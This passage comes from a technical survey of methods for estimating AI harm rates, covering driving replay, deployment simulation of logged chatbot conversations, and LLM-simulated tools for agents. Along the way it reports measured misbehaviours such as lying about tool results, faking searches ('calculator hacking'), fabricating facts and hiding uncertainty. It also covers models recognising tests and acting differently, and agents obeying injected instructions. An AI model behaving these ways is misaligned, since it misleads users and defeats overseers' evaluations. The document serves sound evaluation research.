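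Bergamini and colleagues looked at individual cases and found that some of the 60 rear collisions were false, because the planner had only driven slightly slower than the recorded car. Others reflected a real fault, in which the planner failed to set off at a green light and the recorded car behind drove into it. Testing with learned traffic also revealed that the planner would not start at a junction until a neighbouring car moved. Replay had hidden this fault because the neighbouring cars always moved on schedule. The figure of 124 may be too high, since they confirmed that their simulated drivers had the same fault, and some of these cases could be standoffs in which the cars were waiting for each other.

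### Scenarios chosen to make replay fail

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) published the largest recent comparison, *ReactSim-Bench*. They built 2,636 eight-second scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of more than 1,000 hours of recorded driving. In each, the tested car departs from the recording by changing speed, shifting sideways or taking a different direction. They generated these altered drives with a planner, removed those that stayed close to the recording or caused too little interaction, and checked the rest by hand. They then counted the other vehicles that were at fault in a collision with the tested car, for example by hitting it from behind.

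Replay gave 0.98 at-fault colliding vehicles per scenario, and the best learned traffic model gave 0.14. Replay's figure is so high because Zhang and colleagues looked for altered drives that would cause a conflict unless the other vehicles reacted, and replay produced at least one collision in 83% of the scenarios they kept. The tested car also follows a fixed path, so it never brakes to avoid a collision. Replay would produce far fewer collisions in ordinary driving with a driving system that can respond.

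The second figure also doesn't show that the learned traffic behaves like people. A simulated driver that always stopped instantly when needed would score zero without driving like a person. SMART, one of the models with a count of about 0.14, exceeded the benchmark's limit on plausible acceleration in nearly 10% of steps, compared with 0.16% for the recorded vehicles. MTR, another of these models, exceeded the steering limit in 14% of steps.

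Developers often judge a traffic model by how closely it reproduces recordings, but this was a poor guide to how well it reacted:

| Traffic | Average distance from the recording | At-fault colliding vehicles per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 0 m | 0.983 |
| CATK | 0.80 m | 0.143 |
| SMART | 0.80 m | 0.142 |
| TrajTok | 0.83 m | 0.141 |
| VBD | 1.16 m | 0.228 |
| CTG | 1.94 m | 0.620 |
| MTR | 2.55 m | 0.146 |

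The three learned models that stayed closest to the recordings reacted well, but MTR, which strayed furthest, reacted almost as well. Replay matches the recordings perfectly but reacts worst. Zhang and colleagues measured distance from the recordings in a separate test where the model controls every vehicle, including the tested car, so no driver behaves in a way the model did not predict.

### Traffic that reacts and crashes more often

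*REINS* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a difference in the opposite direction. It tested two planners on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, first in pure replay and then with recorded vehicles within 50 metres able to react. Such a vehicle switched to the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead, once it began to interact with the tested car. With reactive vehicles, the collision rate rose from 6.12% to 6.94% for the paper's own planner and from 12.78% to 15.36% for the strongest competitor.

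Cui and colleagues don't explain the increase. It may arise because the formula lets a car brake for a vehicle ahead but not steer away from one beside it, or because a car under the formula's control leaves less room than the recorded driver did. Their count, unlike that of Zhang and colleagues, includes collisions that the tested car causes, and even cases where it leaves the drivable lane without touching anyone.

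A third comparison suggests that the choice of reaction model matters a great deal. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran one planner through difficult nuPlan scenes with three kinds of traffic. It collided in 1.53% of cases with replayed traffic, 2.33% with the formula-based Intelligent Driver Model, and 1.45% with a learned model that reacts. Replay therefore appears to hide crashes when compared only with the Intelligent Driver Model, but to exaggerate them slightly when compared only with the learned model.

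The choice of reaction model can also reverse the ranking of two planners. On the same difficult scenes, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 75 out of 100 and the learned planner Diffusion Planner scored 69 when the surrounding cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model. When learned models drove the surrounding cars, PDM-Closed scored 67 and Diffusion Planner scored 76. PDM-Closed uses the Intelligent Driver Model in its own planning, so it may benefit from traffic that follows the same formula. *CaRL* (2025) also reports that the effect of reactive traffic depends on the planner. Diffusion Planner's score fell from 90 in replay to 83 among cars driven by the formula, while PDM-Closed stayed above 92 in both.

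A recorded human drive is also an unreliable baseline in reactive traffic. Peng and colleagues found that in ordinary scenes it scored 76 among formula-driven cars and 94 among learned ones, although the human had completed the same drives on real roads. The recorded human can't respond when the traffic reacts to their car. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) warns that its new planner's small advantages over a replayed human, 2.6 percentage points on following distance and 1.9 on side clearance, may come from this passivity rather than from better driving.

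### What decides the direction of the bias

Replay makes both kinds of error at once, so the measured rate is

$$\text{replay rate} = \text{true rate} + \text{false crashes} - \text{hidden crashes}$$

where each term is a share of runs. Replay overstates harm when false crashes outnumber hidden ones, and understates it when they don't. Suppose 30 of 10,000 replays end in a crash, real drivers would have prevented 20 of those, and replay misses another 15 that real drivers' reactions would have caused. The true count is 30 − 20 + 15 = 25. The total looks respectable, but two thirds of the crashes it contains are false, and 15 of the 25 real ones are missing.

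The balance between false crashes and hidden failures depends first on how the candidate drives. A system that is slower than the recorded driver, or enters a space that others could easily have left for it, will produce mostly false crashes. If it relies on other people to move first or make room, replay will tend to hide its failures. The balance also depends on the choice of scenes, so the figure of 0.98 from Zhang and colleagues can't be assumed to hold in ordinary traffic. Because none of these studies compared replay with real roads, each shows only how replay differs from one traffic model, and errors in that model can reverse the direction of the difference.

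Hidden crashes can at most lower the estimate to zero, because replay can't hide more crashes than really occur. But when harm is rare, false crashes can raise the estimate far above the true rate. If the true rate is one crash in a million runs and replay produces one false crash in 1,000, the estimate is about 1,000 times too high.

Evaluators therefore often discard crashes that don't appear to be the candidate's fault. *NAVSIM* (2024), a widely used replay test, ignores some of these crashes, such as those that happen while the tested car is stationary. This removes many false crashes, but it can also remove real evidence. In the test by Bergamini and colleagues, the same rule would have discarded collisions in which the planner's car was stopped at a green light.

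### Time and distance from the recording

The bias usually grows during a run, because small differences in driving add up. In the street example, the candidate is 8 metres behind the recorded car's position after 4 seconds, 16 metres after 8 seconds, and 20 metres when the false crash occurs.

The same delay can hide a danger. Suppose there is no car behind, and a pedestrian steps out just in front of the recorded car after 10 seconds, 150 metres down the street. The candidate arrives 1.5 seconds later, when the pedestrian has walked another 2 metres and may be out of its path. *Validity Learning on Failures* (2024) notes that a large departure from the recorded path can make staged hazards useless in this way, especially in long scenarios.

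A change of direction distorts the replay more than a delay does. If the candidate turns into a side street that the recorded car passed, the recording contains only the traffic that the car's sensors saw there, so a busy street may look empty. Drone recordings such as highD avoid this within the area they film, but the vehicles in them still can't react to the candidate.

### Short replays and partly reactive traffic

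The simplest remedy is to stop the simulation before the differences become large. In NAVSIM, the candidate receives real sensor data once, plans a path for the next four seconds, and gets no further input while the simulator carries out the plan. After four seconds in the street example, the car behind is still 12 metres away, so no false crash occurs, but neither can a crash that takes longer to develop. As *BLUE* (2026) points out, the test leaves out long-term interaction and errors that compound as a system responds to the results of its own driving.

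*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) recovers some of this by adding short replays that start near the recorded position instead of on it, using synthetic camera views. Its comparison used 244 original starting points and 4,164 synthetic ones. The scores correlated strongly with those from longer runs in the nuPlan simulator, and the displaced starts exposed a wider range of failures than standard reactive tests. This is good evidence that the method can rank planners much as the simulator would. To estimate a crash rate, the evaluator would also need to know how often the candidate reaches each displaced position through its own driving.

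Another remedy is to let some of the recorded vehicles react. In *Waymax* (2023), they keep to their recorded paths but adjust their speed, which prevents the false rear-end crash in the street example. They still can't swerve, so the cyclist in the earlier example remains safe however badly the candidate drives. *LimSim* (2023) takes control of a vehicle only when the candidate affects it, and later returns it to its recorded path. Peng and colleagues use distance, relative speed and heading to choose the vehicles most likely to interact with the tested car, let those react, and replay the rest.

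These mixtures keep most of the traffic as recorded, which limits how much the evaluator has to trust the reaction model. But that model still controls the vehicles nearest the candidate, which are the most likely to collide with it.

*A Needle in a Haystack* (2021) proposes tracking how far the tested system has departed from the original vehicle's path, and switching from replay to simulated drivers when the difference becomes significant. An evaluator who uses only replay could use the same measurement to judge how much to trust a crash, since a crash is more credible when the tested system is close to the recorded path than when it is 20 metres away.

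### Re-rendered camera views

A candidate that drives from camera images needs images from its own position as well as the locations of other vehicles, and the recording shows the street only from the recorded car's position. Simulators can reconstruct a scene from the recording and render it from new positions, but *Point as Skeleton* (2026) notes that such reconstructions are most reliable near the recorded path. Further away, the candidate's view may include sides of a vehicle that no camera captured.

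In *RECAST*, Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured how much the appearance of a reconstructed car affects whether a planner avoids hitting it. They reconstructed nine street scenes, removed all the moving vehicles except one, and had that car cut in, approach head-on or stand still facing the tested car. They changed only the other car's appearance and kept its controller, the planner and the background the same. With the car as reconstructed from the recording, often with missing or distorted surfaces, the planner avoided a collision in 12 of 54 runs. With a complete model of the car, generated from a single recorded image, it avoided a collision in 34 of 54, a difference of 41 percentage points (95% interval 26 to 56).

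Two other ways of generating a complete car gave 30 and 33 collision-free runs against the same background, so most of the improvement seems to come from showing the planner a whole vehicle rather than from the particular method. An evaluator who used the incomplete car would have attributed 42 collisions to the planner, at least 22 more than with the complete one. The remaining 20 collisions do not measure the planner's real crash rate either, because Zhao and colleagues staged every encounter and had no real drive for comparison.

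## Replaying conversations and simulating tools for language models

Logged conversations can be replayed to test a chatbot, much as recorded traffic can be replayed to test a self-driving car. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI have a candidate model continue old conversations, a method they call *deployment simulation*. They also compared their forecasts with real use after release, which none of the driving studies did.

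### From old conversations to a forecast

The procedure has five steps:

1. The evaluator picks user messages at random from recent traffic, keeps each conversation up to and including that message, and discards the rest. The part that remains is the *prefix*.
2. The candidate model writes a reply to each prefix, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
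4. For each kind of misbehaviour, the evaluator fixes the instructions for a grader (another language model), which then labels every new reply. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels real replies from the new model, and the evaluator compares the two rates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hate speech to false claims of having finished a task. They left out enterprise accounts, coding agents, the developer interface and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't cover those uses.

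The team made blind forecasts only for GPT-5.4 and predicted the earlier models' results in retrospect. It registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The results below use the second set.

The same grader labels the simulated and the real replies, so comparing them tests the simulation but not the grader. If the grader misses half the cases in both samples, the forecast can match the rate measured in the real replies while both are half the true rate. Grader errors can also distort a comparison between models. According to the newsletter writer thezvi in *GPT 5.5*, replies to production-like prompts suggested that GPT-5.5 pretended to be human more often than its predecessor, but OpenAI suspected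 that the grader was raising more false alarms about one model than the other.

### Why one new reply is only partly a replay

Write $h$ for a prefix and $q(h)$ for the probability that the candidate's reply to it is a misbehaviour. Let $D_{\text{old}}(h)$ be how often that prefix occurs in the old traffic, and $D_{\text{new}}(h)$ how often it will occur once the candidate is in service. Then

$$\text{true rate} = \sum_h D_{\text{new}}(h)\,q(h) \qquad\qquad \text{forecast} = \sum_h D_{\text{old}}(h)\,q(h)$$

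As in driving replay, estimating $q$ requires no importance weights, and in a faithful environment it requires no modelling either. Only the mix of prefixes comes from the recording, and that mix can be wrong if users start asking for different things. Suppose a model misreports its work in 1 of every 1,000 replies about code and never elsewhere. If 5% of the old prefixes are about code, the forecast is 5 misreports per 100,000 replies. If the new model is better at coding and users respond by doubling the share of prefixes about code, the actual rate is 10 per 100,000.

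The mix can also be wrong because the old model wrote the earlier replies in each prefix. By the tenth message, a candidate that flatters its users might have led some of them into kinds of conversation that never arose with the old model. The simulation instead has the candidate continue conversations that the old model had kept from developing that way.

Driving replay continues even though the other cars don't react. Deployment simulation stops after one reply, so an unresponsive user can't distort the result, but the evaluator never sees what the reply leads to. This limitation matters more for a rate per conversation than for a rate per reply. If each conversation contains ten replies and 10 in 100,000 replies are bad, between 10 and 100 in 100,000 conversations contain a bad reply, depending on how much the bad replies cluster. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary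 experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

That finding may not carry over to systems that work alone for hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, it failed in new ways that existing pre-release evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

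### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a test that OpenAI already used for launch decisions, made up of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The test covers nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the test did so in 7.

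The gap between the simulation and the hard prompts is somewhat smaller than it looks. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremist content, where the measured failure rate stayed at zero from one model to the next and so gave no prediction. Without those three cases, the simulation got 9 of 10 right and the hard prompts 7 of 10. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation got 8 right and the hard prompts 9, so neither did much better than chance.

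Across 60 pairs of forecast and realised rates, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where an error by a factor of two counts equally for rare and common behaviours. A high correlation is easy to get here because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every release. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing the rates of GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study.

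Reusing the old rates is in fact a hard baseline to beat. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The score for each behaviour was

$$-\big[K\ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\big]\,/\,N$$

where $p$ is the forecast and the grader flagged $K$ of $N$ real replies. It penalises a forecast for making the actual count improbable, and common behaviours weigh most. The table shows some of the forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

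| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
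| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation did very well at estimating the rate of lying about tool results, which had tripled, and badly at estimating the rate of fabricated facts, which had barely changed. These two results nearly cancel in the overall score, and most of the remaining deficit comes from calculator hacking. The simulation beat the old rate in 8 of the 11 cases where a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. But an evaluator doesn't know before release which behaviours' rates will change.

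Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, 12 were too low, 7 were too high and 1 matched the realised rate. That split could easily be chance. The sizes of the errors are more worrying, because all five errors larger than a factor of two were underestimates, while the largest overestimate was only about 1.5 times the realised rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times across all releases. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but a median doesn't describe the worst cases.

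The least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the realised rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Compared with GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, the forecast implied that the behaviour would almost disappear, but its rate tripled. Calculator hacking is also the method's best success at finding failures. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before that release. This result is encouraging, but it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour that the team looked for in retrospect.

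### Old conversations or an unfaithful environment

A forecast can fail because the prefixes are out of date or because the simulated product differs from the real one. Once the new model is in service, the evaluator can separate the two by running the simulation again on the new model's own conversations:

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{actual rate}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{simulated, old prefixes}}{\text{simulated, new prefixes}}}_{\text{effect of old prefixes}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{simulated, new prefixes}}{\text{actual rate}}}_{\text{effect of the environment}}$$

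The effects can cancel. If old prefixes halve the estimated rate and the unfaithful environment doubles it, the forecast is correct only because the two errors offset each other, and they may not do so in the next forecast.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfectly faithful environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from that used in the live product, and they have since corrected this. Tools are a harder problem because the results of a web search or a file listing depend on the state of the outside world at that moment.

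The result is reassuring about old prefixes, since that part of the error includes both the change in what users ask and the old model's earlier replies. But successive GPT-5 models are closely related, and Williams and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

The rates also change while a single model is deployed. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than between releases, although the reverse was true for the behaviours that changed most. OpenAI was also updating its instructions to the models during this time, so the cause is unclear. If the variation comes from users, sampling only the latest conversations should improve the forecasts.

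### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when its situation looks like a test, and this *evaluation awareness* biases any estimate from the test. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked separate copies of the model to classify each run as a test or real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment evaluation, and for *metagaming*, OpenAI's word for reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen.

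| Measure | Real use | Simulated deployment | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Mentions an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

Simulated conversations were far closer to real use than any conventional test was. This is unsurprising, because the prompts were real and the classifier relied heavily on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. The comparison used GPT-5.2 on its own conversations, so it doesn't show whether a newer model would notice that an older one had written the earlier replies.

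*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models on a test of whether agents respect warnings they meet during a task, and on similar situations in real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). An evaluator who relied on the test would have overestimated how often these models ignore warnings. People usually worry about the opposite bias, where a model behaves well because it recognises the test and the harm estimate is too low.

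Awareness of the evaluation doesn't seem to explain the gap by itself. When Hsu and Arnesen told the agents that they were in an evaluation, performance did not change significantly. Telling them what the evaluation measured did change performance, in opposite directions depending on whether the statement was correct. Infobae reports a success rate of 61.3% in runs where the model correctly inferred that the test was about heeding warnings, and 22.8% where it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions. A model that expects planted instructions has some reason to ignore an unexpected warning. The test situations only approximately matched real ones, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

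Newer models may be harder to test in this way. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation among the company's ways of understanding how models behave in use. But according to Infobae, OpenAI also warned that inconsistent tool responses can reveal to a model that a replayed conversation is artificial, and that an environment one generation of models takes for real can look artificial to the next. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. The figures for GPT-5.2 therefore can't be used as estimates for a current model.

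### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators have no access to a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for sharing their chats. On 100,000 of these conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using WildChat, they could also predict which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, versus 50% by guessing.

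Individual predictions can miss by much more than the average. In their companion study, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of WildChat predictions fell within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 is therefore compatible with a real rate of about 1 to 110 per 100,000. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents and tools, such as false claims of completed work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting, so the sample contains little of the long, tool-heavy work in which those failures occur.

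Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A grader can hardly tell that a model is hiding doubts if it can't read the reasoning that contains them.

WildChat seems more useful for ranking models than for estimating their failure rates. Sheahan and Carroll used it to rank 15 models from four companies by how often a grader found anything wrong with their replies. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, an automated audit that uses invented scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Petri targets rare, high-stakes behaviour, so this could mean that everyday failures predict serious ones. Sheahan and Carroll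 also consider another possible explanation, that ordinary failures dominate Petri's total scores too.

### Simulating the tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read files, run programs and contact other services. Evaluators can seldom restore all of those systems to the state they were in during the original task, and running an unreleased agent on the live systems would be dangerous, so evaluators usually have another language model simulate the tools.

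ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues published in 2024, pioneered this approach. It used GPT-4 to imitate 311 tools in 144 test cases, and even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of them. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) puts the time needed at about 15 minutes, compared with 8 hours for a real test environment. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found to be realistic. Li and colleagues call the other 31.2% a false positive rate, but it is the share of *reported* failures that were wrong, and it does not measure how many real failures the imitation missed. If that share applied equally to the safest agent, its failure rate would fall from 23.9% to about 16%, before adding any missed failures.

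Williams and colleagues built a more elaborate simulator and tested it on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to an agent running on GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 took over the agent's final turn, while GPT-5.4 played the part of the tools. The simulator had four aids:

- The original run, so that an identical call could get an identical result, including any network failure that occurred at the time.
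- A copy of the code as it stood at that moment, on which the simulator could actually execute commands.
- A searchable collection of past tool calls and their responses.
- Read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, they showed a discriminator (another GPT-5.4 model) a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. Without the aids, it mistook the simulated continuation for the real one in 11.6% of cases. With all four aids, it did so in 49.5% of cases, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

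A simulator can produce runs that look real individually and still get the failure rate wrong. Suppose a tool breaks down in 1% of real runs and never in simulated ones. Given pairs of one real and one simulated run, a discriminator that detects only breakdowns identifies the real run in that 1% of pairs and guesses in the rest, so it is right in 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 50.5% of cases. It mistakes the simulated run for the real one in the other 49.5%, exactly the published figure. If the agent does something harmful in a tenth of the runs with a breakdown and in no others, the true harm rate is 0.1%, but the simulated rate is zero.

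An event's real and simulated rates can differ by at most twice the margin by which the best possible discriminator's accuracy exceeds 50%. A margin of 0.5 percentage points therefore allows a difference of up to 1,000 per 100,000, many times the rate of calculator hacking. An ordinary discriminator may miss differences that a better one would detect, so even this loose limit isn't guaranteed when it is calculated from an ordinary discriminator's accuracy.

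Williams and colleagues say that unexpected tool failures often induce misaligned behaviour, which is one reason they let the simulator reproduce failures from the original run. This works less well when the candidate takes a different route, because the original run then contains no matching call. Driving replay has the same weakness when the car leaves its recorded path.

Simpler simulators never let a tool call fail. In *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), every call gets an invented but correctly formatted response, and the run continues as if the call had succeeded. This is a reasonable way to study whether an agent will attempt something harmful, but it could overestimate completed harm, because some of those calls would have failed in reality. It also misses any harm that begins when an agent mishandles an error.

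A better check of the failure rate is to simulate a model that is already in use and compare the rates. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own coding tasks with simulated tools, its rates of misaligned behaviour roughly matched those in real use, and OpenAI describes them as "just about, within error bars". The same simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned in most categories. The match for GPT-5.4 is good evidence that the simulator works when the agent behaves much as it did in the original run, which is also when copying from that run helps most.

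### A correct reply and the wrong state

A tool call usually changes stored data as well as returning a message. Cancelling a booking, for example, also frees the room, creates a refund and adds a log entry. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can keep track of such changes. They gave seven models 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments. For each call, a model was given the stored data and the tool's code, and had to predict both the reply and the new state of the data. The researchers then compared the predictions with the results of running the code.

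The models predicted the resulting state correctly in 99–100% of cases when a call changed nothing, but in only 10–23% when it changed something. Accuracy was 36–72% for calls that changed one item and at most 4% for calls that changed five. It was slightly higher for some larger updates, mostly repetitive ones such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar.

These errors were hard to detect from the replies. For four of the models, the reply to the agent was still exactly right in 50–64% of the failures involving three or more changes. On one call, which checked a one-time password and changed five items, all seven models got the final state wrong, but six returned the correct reply.

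The scoring is strict, since it counts a slightly wrong timestamp as a failure even though that would rarely matter for harm. But values that exist only once the code runs, such as timestamps, appeared in just 23–28% of the failures with three or more changes. More seriously, the models left out new records in 68–79% of those failures where a call should have created something.

Omissions like these tend to hide side effects. If an agent cancels the wrong customer's booking and the simulator never creates the refund, an evaluator who inspects the simulated accounts will find less damage than the mistake would have caused in the real system. Errors in the simulated state can also cause failures that wouldn't have happened in the real system. If the cancelled booking still appears in the simulation, the agent may cancel it again, and a grader may blame the agent for the repetition.

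Running the code, where possible, avoids the problem. GPT-5.4 played the tools in OpenAI's coding simulation. In EnvSimBench, where it had to answer without extended reasoning, it correctly predicted the new state for only 22.7% of state-changing calls. In OpenAI's simulation, it could run many commands on a copy of the code instead of predicting their effects. *AgentCanary* (2026) goes further and gives agents a working Linux system with local stand-ins for web, mail and business services. Agents there can leave a job half done or have to recover from an error, situations that scripted replies tend to remove. The stand-ins are still simplifications, and someone has to build each one.

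### Do more faithful environments show more harm?

Li and colleagues surveyed 40 safety tests for agents and argue that realistic environments consistently reveal more unsafe behaviour than artificial ones. Their main example compares ToolEmu's 23.9% with the 50–86% rates of unsafe behaviour reported by OpenAgentSafety, which runs agents with real tools in isolated containers. If they are right, most published rates are too low, because only 5 of the 40 tests use containers or live systems.

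The two figures measure different things, however. OpenAgentSafety's rate counts only tasks in which the agent had an opportunity to act unsafely, whereas ToolEmu's is for the safest agent on its own cases. If half of OpenAgentSafety's tasks offered such an opportunity, a rate of 50% among those would be 25% of all tasks, almost the same as ToolEmu's figure. The tests also differ in their tasks, agents and graders, any of which could account for the gap.

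Li and colleagues' own experiments offer somewhat better evidence. They ran the same twelve models on two tests of whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in its data. In AgentDojo, which they class as containerised, the attacks succeeded in 40–100% of cases, depending on the model. In the less realistic InjecAgent, the attacks never succeeded against ten of the twelve models. The two tests also used different attacks and tasks, so the comparison still can't isolate the effect of realism.

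A fair test would hold the agent, tasks and grader fixed and change only the environment. Williams and colleagues came close when they ran GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks with simulated tools, and the rates hardly differed from those in real use. For calculator hacking in ordinary chat, the unfaithful environment made the estimate far too low, as Li and colleagues would expect. Hsu and Arnesen instead found that agents ignored warnings more often in the artificial test than in real work. The direction of the bias seems to depend on what the artificial environment leaves out and on what the model thinks the test is about, so an evaluator can't correct for low realism by raising every estimate.

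## Running a policy inside a learned model, and how its errors add up

A language model that simulates a coding agent's tools is one kind of learned environment model. For robots and cars, evaluators usually train the environment model themselves, on the same stored experience that they could otherwise reweight, and then run the candidate policy inside it. Wang and colleagues call this *model-mediated evaluation*, to distinguish it from using a model to plan during operation or to train a policy on simulated runs.

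### From a log to imagined runs

The procedure has four steps:

1. The evaluator cuts the log into transitions, each consisting of a situation, an action and the situation that followed, and trains a model to predict what follows from the other two.
2. The evaluator chooses the situations in which the imagined runs will start.
3. The candidate policy picks an action, the model predicts the next situation, and the two alternate until the run reaches a set length or ends in harm.
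4. A rule labels each imagined run as harmful or harmless, and the share of harmful runs is the estimate.

In symbols, the third step repeats

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim \hat T(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $\pi$ is the real candidate policy and $\hat T$ is the learned model. Imagined runs are cheap, so the evaluator can make millions of them and almost eliminate the sampling error in the last step. The uncertainty that comes from the log remains. The warehouse log contains about 4 injuries, and a million imagined runs add no evidence to those 4.

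Xue and colleagues follow these steps, with some changes, to generate missing safety violations for training. They start from stored situations, add random noise to the policy's actions, and discard every imagined run without a violation. This is reasonable for teaching a policy what to avoid, but it would ruin an estimate of a harm rate, because discarding the safe runs removes the denominator and the noise turns the candidate into a different policy.

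Imagined runs that start where real runs start give a harm rate per run, but they have to be long, which gives the model's errors more time to build up. Xue and colleagues therefore prefer short runs that start from situations in the middle of the log. But the result then describes a run in which the old policy acts first and the candidate takes over, much as a candidate chatbot adds one reply to an old conversation.

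An evaluator can also avoid long rollouts by training a second network to predict later harm from each situation, one imagined step at a time. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) prove in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* that such predictions can grow without limit when the starting situations come from the log and the model generates what follows. The model may lead to situations that the log rarely or never contains, and training doesn't correct the predictions there. Scoring complete imagined runs avoids this problem.

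### What a table of counts already gives

The simplest environment model is a table of how often each outcome followed each action. In the warehouse log, a person appears in 1,000 of 100,000 runs, and 4 of the 20 swerves near a person cause an injury. Combining these frequencies with the new policy's 50% chance of swerving gives

$$0.01 \times 0.5 \times \tfrac{4}{20} = 0.001$$

which is exactly what the reweighted log gave. The two methods agree because they are nearly the same calculation. Write $n(s)$ for the number of times situation $s$ occurs in the log, $n(s,a)$ for the number of times the old policy took action $a$ there, and $x(s,a)$ for the number of injuries that followed. For one-decision runs like these,

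$$\sum_{s,a} \frac{n(s)}{n}\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{x(s,a)}{n(s,a)} \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{n(s_i,a_i)/n(s_i)}\,h_i$$

The left side is the table's prediction, and the right side is the weighted count of injuries, with the old policy's observed frequencies in place of its true probabilities. *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) calls this the plug-in estimate and notes that it works even when the old policy is unknown, which helps when people made the recorded decisions.

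Using observed frequencies also removes some noise. Suppose that by chance the old robot swerved near people 25 times instead of 20, and caused 5 injuries. Fixed weights of 25 give 5 × 25 / 100,000 = 0.00125, whereas the table gives 0.01 × 0.5 × 5/25 = 0.001. According to a formula in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026), chance variation in which actions the old policy took no longer contributes to the variance, but chance variation in what followed those actions still does. Outcomes account for most of the variance in the warehouse, so the typical error falls only from 0.0005 to 0.00045.

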